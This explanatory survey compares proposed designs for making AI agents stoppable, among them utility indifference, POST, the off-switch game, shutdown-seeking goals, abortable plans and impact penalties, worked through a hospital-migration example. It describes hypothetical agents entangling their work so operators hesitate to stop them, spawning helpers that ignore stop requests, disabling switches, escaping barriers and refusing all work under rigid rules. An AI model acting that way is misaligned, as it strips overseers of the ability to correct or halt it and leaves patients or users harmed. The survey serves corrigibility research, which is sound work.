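Some researchers try to design agents that have no reason to avoid being stopped. Others give the agent a duty, such as keeping its plans easy to call off. The first approach helps only with deliberate entanglement, so it wouldn't change a hospital agent that habitually moves names before doses. A duty can also cover accidental entanglement, but someone has to specify what it requires. Nearly all the evidence for either approach comes from proofs, thought experiments and small simulations.

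### Compensating an agent for a stop

*Utility indifference* compensates an agent for being stopped, so that it neither seeks nor avoids a stop request. In Carey and Everitt's version, the designer writes one score for doing the task and another for shutting down, then adds a bonus to the shutdown score. The bonus is the score the agent expects if nobody stops it, minus the score it expects if somebody does.

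Suppose the hospital's agent gets 10 points for finishing the migration uninterrupted and 0 if the operator stops it. The chance of being stopped is 30 per cent if it moves one patient at a time, but only 10 per cent if it moves all the names first, because the operator would hesitate to interrupt. Without a bonus for being stopped, the agent expects 7 points from moving one patient at a time and 9 from moving all the names first, so it moves the names first. With a bonus of 10 points for being stopped, it expects 10 either way and gains nothing by discouraging the operator.

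The agent also gains nothing by preparing for a stop, because it plans as if no stop request could arrive. If names-first saves a few minutes and raises the task score to 10.1, the agent will choose it, even if a stop would leave many records half moved. It won't spend a minute noting which lists are half copied, either, because the note is useful only if somebody interrupts the work.

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference works as intended under four conditions. One is that every plan open to the agent is cautious, meaning that stopping the agent would do no harm on average. A badly entangled plan breaks that condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to the hospital case. They also warn that an agent designed this way may create helper programs that ignore stop requests.

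*Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the agent prepare for being stopped. The agent adds up its scores in two hypothetical worlds, one where somebody imposes a stop request and one where nobody does. The weight on each world is fixed, so the agent can't improve its total by making a request less likely. It can improve its total by preparing for the world where it has to stop.

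The shutdown score determines what the agent prepares for. In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent loses points if it fails to shut down and loses nothing otherwise. It would therefore avoid creating disobedient helpers, but leaving records half-moved would not lower its score. Their theorem for causal indifference assumes that the agent's best plan is cautious.

A designer could instead lower the shutdown score by the amount of harm a stop would do. If a stop would do 45 units of harm under names-first and 5 under the careful plan, an agent that weighted the two worlds equally would give up to 40 units of task score to follow the careful plan. This would cover all three forms of entanglement, including accidental entanglement, but only as far as the designer could measure the harm.

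### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is roughly the agent's life up to shutdown. A POST agent might prefer to move more patients when comparing two five-hour lives or two ten-hour lives. But it has no preference between any five-hour life and any ten-hour one, even if someone makes one of them much better.

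Outside simple games, an agent can't choose when it will be shut down, but it can affect how likely shutdown is at any given time. Thornley argues that a competent POST agent would act as if it couldn't. It would compare plans separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown, and it wouldn't try to make shutdown less likely if doing so left it worse off at every length.

Suppose the agent values each patient whose orders it moves completely, and the only possible stop comes halfway through:

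| Plan | Patients moved if stopped at 5 hours | Patients moved if it runs for 10 hours | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient at a time | 500 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Names first | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

An ordinary agent expects to move 850 patients with the one-at-a-time plan and 900 with the names-first plan, so it chooses names-first. A POST agent ignores these expected totals in the last column. Moving patients one at a time is better if the agent stops after five hours and just as good if it runs for ten, so it picks that plan even though the entanglement would have carried no penalty.

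This good result depends on the agent valuing partial progress. If it cared only about a finished migration, it would value the plans equally and choose between them at random. The result can also change if entanglement helps with the task. Suppose names-first saves an hour, in which the agent can move 100 patients from another clinic. Names-first is then better by 100 patients if the agent runs for ten hours and worse by 500 if it stops after five. A POST agent that plans as if an early stop had a fixed chance below one in six will choose names-first.

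Thornley describes a similar case in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its off button because that is the most convenient place. He calls this accidental resistance and recommends several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. This helps when a button might be blocked, but it does little for entanglement, because every button would leave the same half-moved records. His suggestion of making resistance burdensome is more useful here. If the hospital required extra paperwork for large batches, that small burden would lead an otherwise indifferent agent to choose smaller ones, though it would have to be larger to outweigh a saved hour.

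A POST agent might also, in some cases, entangle its work to make a stop less likely. Suppose that on half its jobs the agent gets slow computers, runs for the full ten hours and earns 2 points. On the other half it gets fast computers and would earn 5 points over ten hours, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the operator wants them back early, in which case the agent earns only 2. One in six of the ten-hour runs then has fast computers, so those runs average 2.5 points. If the agent entangles its work enough to cut the chance of a stop to 20 per cent, four in nine of the ten-hour runs have fast computers and their average rises to 3.3, while the runs that end early are still worth 2. The agent therefore has a reason to make stops less likely, although it has no preference for a longer life.

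This example adapts one of Thornley's, in which the agent builds a robot in advance to resist shutdown. He replies that an agent normally has to give something up to make such preparations, and losing 1 point would be enough to deter the agent here. Entanglement is a harder case because the agent may not have to give up anything.

POST also handles some kinds of stop better than others. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. On that definition, two lives have the same length if the signal arrives at the same time in both, even if the agent spends an extra hour winding down in one. The agent may prefer the longer wind-down because it gets more done. It may also prefer lives in which its work survives, which would give it a reason to make that work hard to undo.

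Such training can also make agents less useful. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins on small grids and to choose equally often between short and long games. The agents did almost as well as possible for whichever length they chose. But Thorstad objects that they would keep choosing the short game half the time even if the long one offered vastly more coins, which he calls a high safety tax.

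Thornley answers that agents in real use face probabilities of running for different lengths of time, rather than a choice between fixed lengths, and that a POST agent can still make long-term investments. It would give up $1 for the user now to earn $3 later if it was likely to be running later. This is a fair reply about planning ahead, but it doesn't help an agent that needs more time. A POST agent an hour short of finishing the migration wouldn't use any resources to ask for an extension.

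Such an agent can also be reckless, because it does not consider that bad behaviour will get it shut down. In another of Thornley's examples, it steals $2 for the user instead of earning $1 honestly, even though theft almost guarantees an early shutdown. He says people could then shut it down and retrain it. This assumes that shutting it down would cause little disruption, but an agent can accidentally entangle its work with critical systems before anyone notices the theft.

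### Agents that are unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. If the person knows what they want and chooses accordingly, waiting is at least as good as acting immediately or switching off.

The same reasoning can give an agent a positive reason to keep stopping cheap. Suppose the hospital's agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its doses are right, in which case finishing is worth 20 units to the hospital. If they are wrong, finishing is worth −40. A pharmacist can tell which is true and stop the agent at a cost of 5. The expected value is

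0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15.

If stopping costs 45, the pharmacist will let even a faulty migration continue, and the expected value falls to

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8.

An agent that shares the hospital's aims would therefore give up as much as 7 units of work to limit the harm that stopping it would do. This holds for any kind of stop the pharmacist uses and any form of entanglement, as long as the agent notices the entanglement.

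An overconfident agent has much less reason to stay easy to stop. If it thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the doses are wrong, being easy to stop is worth just 0.35 units to it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which each agent learned a person's preferences from 30 choices, some of them mistaken. Agents that kept only a single best guess never deferred to the person, while agents that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

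Clark also notes that if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself. Clark cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people make mistakes, an agent with a good model of their wishes can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. A hospital would have trouble telling such an agent from one whose model was wrong.

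A more basic problem is that the agent must already be trying to do what people want, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown mechanism should work even if the designers made serious errors in the agent's beliefs or goals. It recommends a small, simple module that doesn't depend on the rest of the system being right. Such a module could freeze the agent, but one simple enough to verify probably couldn't sort out unfinished work, such as a half-copied medication list.

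### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests giving an AI system the main goal of being turned off and the secondary goal of doing its useful task. This is meant as a failsafe in case the system turns out to be more capable than its developers expected.

The system would run inside two barriers, with a shutdown button between them. Developers would make the outer barrier as strong as possible and the inner one just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the system through. For instance, if they worried about the system gaining unrestricted access to the web, they could create a web page that shuts it down when it visits. If the system couldn't get through the inner barrier, its best option would be to do its task.

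A system with this goal has no reason to make people reluctant to stop it. In another version of the proposal, developers promise to shut the system down once it has done its work well. The system might then try to avoid becoming indispensable, because developers who depended on it might break their promise.

The design also takes the decision away from the operator, because the system presses its own button. Conitzer points out that people may be too fond of a system's benefits to shut it down when they should. But the system may press the button at a bad time for them. The hospital's agent might find the button five hours into the migration and stop work at once, causing the same harm as a freeze.

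Conitzer describes a worse version of this problem, in which the barrier holds for years and people come to depend on the system, perhaps for their survival, before it works out how to shut itself down. They could go back to an older model, but if the system got past the barrier using a newly published discovery, the older model might use it too. As a partial remedy, Conitzer proposes building barriers from puzzles that a system solves either immediately or never.

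The goal is also hard to specify. A system might delay its shutdown to make sure it succeeds, create other AI systems to keep it switched off, or destroy far more than itself. Conitzer would ask it to shut down "gracefully and quickly", but those words need definitions, and they conflict when work is half finished. The system could also waste effort on escape attempts, though Conitzer expects a sensible one to give up after a while and do its task.

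He sketches a proof that nobody would create a dangerously capable system this way if four assumptions hold: the barrier catches every dangerous ability early enough, developers test a system at that stage before building a stronger one, the system presses the button immediately, and the developers then stop. The last assumption may be the hardest to believe, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the barrier and try again.

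### Plans that people can call off

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that agents make *abortable* plans, which people can call off at any time with very little lasting effect on the world. In his example, someone tells an AI to paint a car pink, and it starts by building tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. An ordinary off switch stops the AI but not the machines. In an abortable plan, the AI builds the machines so that a single instruction makes all of them, including the copies, destroy themselves.

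The abort has to cover everything the agent started, however indirectly. The hospital's agent might have started a program that redirects nurses to the new system, given part of the work to a second agent, and queued letters to family doctors. Before starting each of these, it would need to plan how to end it. Aborting at any point should leave the hospital roughly as it was before the agent began.

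Instructing an agent to keep its plans abortable directly addresses fragile intermediate states, because a plan isn't abortable if halting it halfway leaves problems that aborting can't fix. It also discourages connections to shared infrastructure that nobody can remove without disruption. It does much less about people's dependence on the agent. If the agent has answered pharmacists' questions for two years, the instruction won't bring back the staff who used to answer them.

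An abort is closest to a safe-state stop followed by an undo, since it requires some action after the request. An operator who wants a freeze could set each helper program to end by itself unless someone renews it every ten minutes. But if the program that redirects nurses ended this way, they would see empty lists in the old system. That program would need a safe state to fall back on, like a valve that springs shut when the power fails.

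The extra planning takes time, and the agent would have to hold back actions that have no good abort, such as sending the letters.

### Penalties for large effects

Designers can also discourage entanglement by penalizing large or irreversible effects, an approach Krakovna and colleagues tested. A related method, *attainable utility preservation*, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals.

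Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts this method for an agent that can't observe everything. The designer chooses *k* measures, each between 0 and 1. For each measure *uᵢ*, the agent predicts its value if the agent acts and if it does nothing for one step. The penalty is the average size of the difference:

(1/*k*) Σ |*E*[*uᵢ* if it does nothing] − *E*[*uᵢ* if it acts]|.

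The hospital might choose three measures: the share of patients whose orders are complete in one system, the chance that laboratory results would still arrive if someone disconnected the agent, and the chance that staff could answer dose questions without it. Moving all the names at once lowers the share of complete orders from 1 to 0, which gives a penalty of about 0.33. Moving one patient lowers the share by 0.001, which gives a penalty of about 0.0003.

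Nayebi suggests that designers could ignore penalties below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent could move up to 30 patients at a time without penalty. But it could slowly make itself indispensable. If the staff's ability to answer questions fell by 0.002 a day, the daily penalty would be far below the threshold, and the ability would be gone in 500 days. As an alternative, Nayebi suggests rounding every penalty up. With steps of 0.01, moving one patient would incur the same penalty as moving 30, which would encourage the agent to move patients in larger batches.

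The penalty also applies equally to good and bad changes. If the agent had already moved all the names, moving the doses would bring the share of complete orders back from 0 to 1, and the formula would add another 0.33 to the penalty. A strong enough penalty could keep the agent in the fragile state it should be leaving. Designers could penalise only losses, but they would then have to decide which changes count as losses.

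Penalties of this kind can work for a freeze, because they compare acting with doing nothing. They also favour steps that people can undo. They help less with the length of a wind-down, which depends on how the agent interprets the safe state. They reduce the agent's usefulness most when its job is to make a large change.

### Caution as a limit on plans

A penalty lets an agent accept more entanglement if the reward is large enough. Carey and Everitt's algorithm instead treats obedience, vigilance and caution as hard limits on the plans the agent may consider.

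A hospital could use a rough version of caution without the operator's exact utility function. For example, it could rule out any plan under which a freeze could ever do more than 40 units of harm. On the earlier estimates, this would exclude batches of 100 but allow batches of 50. The agent would then choose the fastest plan allowed.

In principle the limit covers every form of entanglement, because it applies to the harm however it arises. It also works for any kind of stop, as long as the hospital specifies which kind. If no plan stays within the limit, the agent shouldn't start, and the hospital has to accept a higher limit or do the job another way.

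### Graceful shutdown

Max Harms proposes training agents so that their only goal is to be correctable. Harms illustrates graceful shutdown with a story about an agent writing an operating system. The agent has started several servers to run tests when the person it works for presses its stop button. It quickly turns off the servers and then itself, because it expects the person would want that. If the person pressed the button repeatedly, it would drop everything and stop instantly.

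The same button can therefore produce a safe-state stop or a freeze, depending on how urgent the request seems. This is convenient and probably how a considerate employee would behave. It deals with leftover programs and with work the agent can tidy up quickly. It makes the agent only slightly less useful while it is working, but the operator has to trust the agent's judgement during the wind-down.

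Harms doesn't present the story as a tested design. An agent might misjudge how urgent a stop is, as Cruise's robotaxi misjudged its collision, so the operator would be safer with two buttons, one of which cuts off the agent's access without consulting it. Undoing the agent's work would also need a separate instruction, since a person who stops an agent may want to keep what it has done.

### Putting the stop ahead of the task

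Several designers rank an agent's objectives so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh the rules about stopping. Nayebi's agent has five, in this order:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large side effects, using the penalty described above.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi adds the five scores together but gives them very different weights. If the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and the smallest side effect that counts scores −0.1, the fourth weight, on side effects, must be more than 200 times the fifth, on the task. Even that small side effect then lowers the total by more than a 20-point gain on the task can raise it.

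This ranking would rule out names-first if the side-effect measures count half-moved records. It would not catch anything those measures miss, such as dependence that builds slowly below a threshold. Waiting for approval at every step also makes the agent much less useful. Working in batches of 30, the hospital's agent would need at least 34 approvals, and a tired pharmacist might start granting them without looking.

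Nayebi proves that such an agent benefits people on average if the operator is vigilant and caution holds "by design". But Nayebi's version of caution concerns the value of shutting down before the agent has done anything, so it doesn't limit the harm of stopping five hours into a migration. Nayebi says the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models, since developers would still have to learn how to estimate the five scores.

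Benavoli and colleagues rank only two things, complying with the shutdown instruction and doing the task. They explain that a large bonus for complying isn't enough, because a big enough task can outweigh any finite bonus. If the agent gets 100 points for complying and 1 for each patient it moves, it does better to ignore a stop request when 1,000 patients remain. An infinite bonus would make every task look equally good, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 1,000.

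One proposed design has the agent rank options first by whether they comply with instructions about shutdown, and consider the task only to break ties. The proposal is to build this ranking in, because an agent might not learn it from examples. If the training data didn't record whether people had asked for a shutdown, the agent would learn to prefer whichever outcome was more common.

Such an agent always obeys a shutdown request, but it may still entangle its work with critical systems before it receives one. Benavoli and colleagues leave time out of their model, and they acknowledge that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate its shutdown button later.

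These designs rely on the agent's surroundings to limit the harm of stopping. Switching off an aircraft's autopilot is safe because a qualified pilot can take over, and designers can build in a fail-safe state for when no pilot is available. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly describes good shutdown behaviour for cases where people have already prepared safe shutdown procedures. Where a fallback exists, it may be enough for the agent to obey a shutdown command, even one that freezes it mid-task. In a hospital without a fallback, an obedient agent can still leave the wards with incomplete orders.

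If "keep stopping cheap" were also at the top of the ranking, it would need an allowance, such as the 40-unit limit. Without one, a hospital agent could never make stopping even slightly more disruptive, so it would refuse to move the first patient. Benavoli and colleagues show the same difficulty with the rule "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that put this rule strictly first might refuse to drive at all.

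### Choosing among the designs

| Design | Entanglement it addresses | Kinds of stop | Main cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Deliberate, in any form | All, if the bonus also covers work lost in an undo | No preparation for handing over the work |
| Causal indifference | Deliberate; accidental too if the shutdown score counts harm | All, if the score covers each kind | Time spent preparing for stops that may never come |
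| POST | Most deliberate entanglement that costs the agent something | Freeze; safe-state stop if the wind-down counts towards length; not undo | No effort to gain useful extra time; recklessness |
| Uncertainty about human wishes | Any form the agent notices | All | Waiting for people to decide |
| Shutdown as the main goal | Deliberate, in any form | Mainly freeze | Escape attempts and sudden loss of the service |
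| Abortable plans | Fragile states and shared infrastructure | Safe-state stop and undo; freeze if helpers end safely by themselves | Extra planning and delayed irreversible steps |
| Impact penalties | Fragile states and shared infrastructure; slow dependence only partly | Freeze and undo | Reluctance to make large changes, even good ones |
| Caution as a limit | Any form whose harm people can measure | Whichever kind they specify | Slower plans, and some jobs ruled out |
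| Graceful shutdown | Leftover programs and quick repairs | Safe-state stop, or freeze if urgent | Little, if the agent deserves trust |
| Five ranked objectives | The same as impact penalties | Freeze and undo | Approval for every action |
| Shutdown instruction ranked first | None directly | Any that the surroundings can absorb | Paying for a fallback |

Some of these designs are incompatible. A POST agent has no preference for an earlier shutdown, so it can't also have shutdown as its main goal. A limit on plans can be combined with almost any other design, because the hospital can enforce it from outside by rejecting large batches before the work begins.

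For the migration, the hospital could get most of the benefit from a limit of 50 patients per batch, helper programs that end safely by themselves, and a separate program to close down the work. It could use all three with agents it can buy now. Keeping the pharmacists able to answer dose questions is harder to automate. The hospital might have them answer without the agent one day a week and accept slower service that day.
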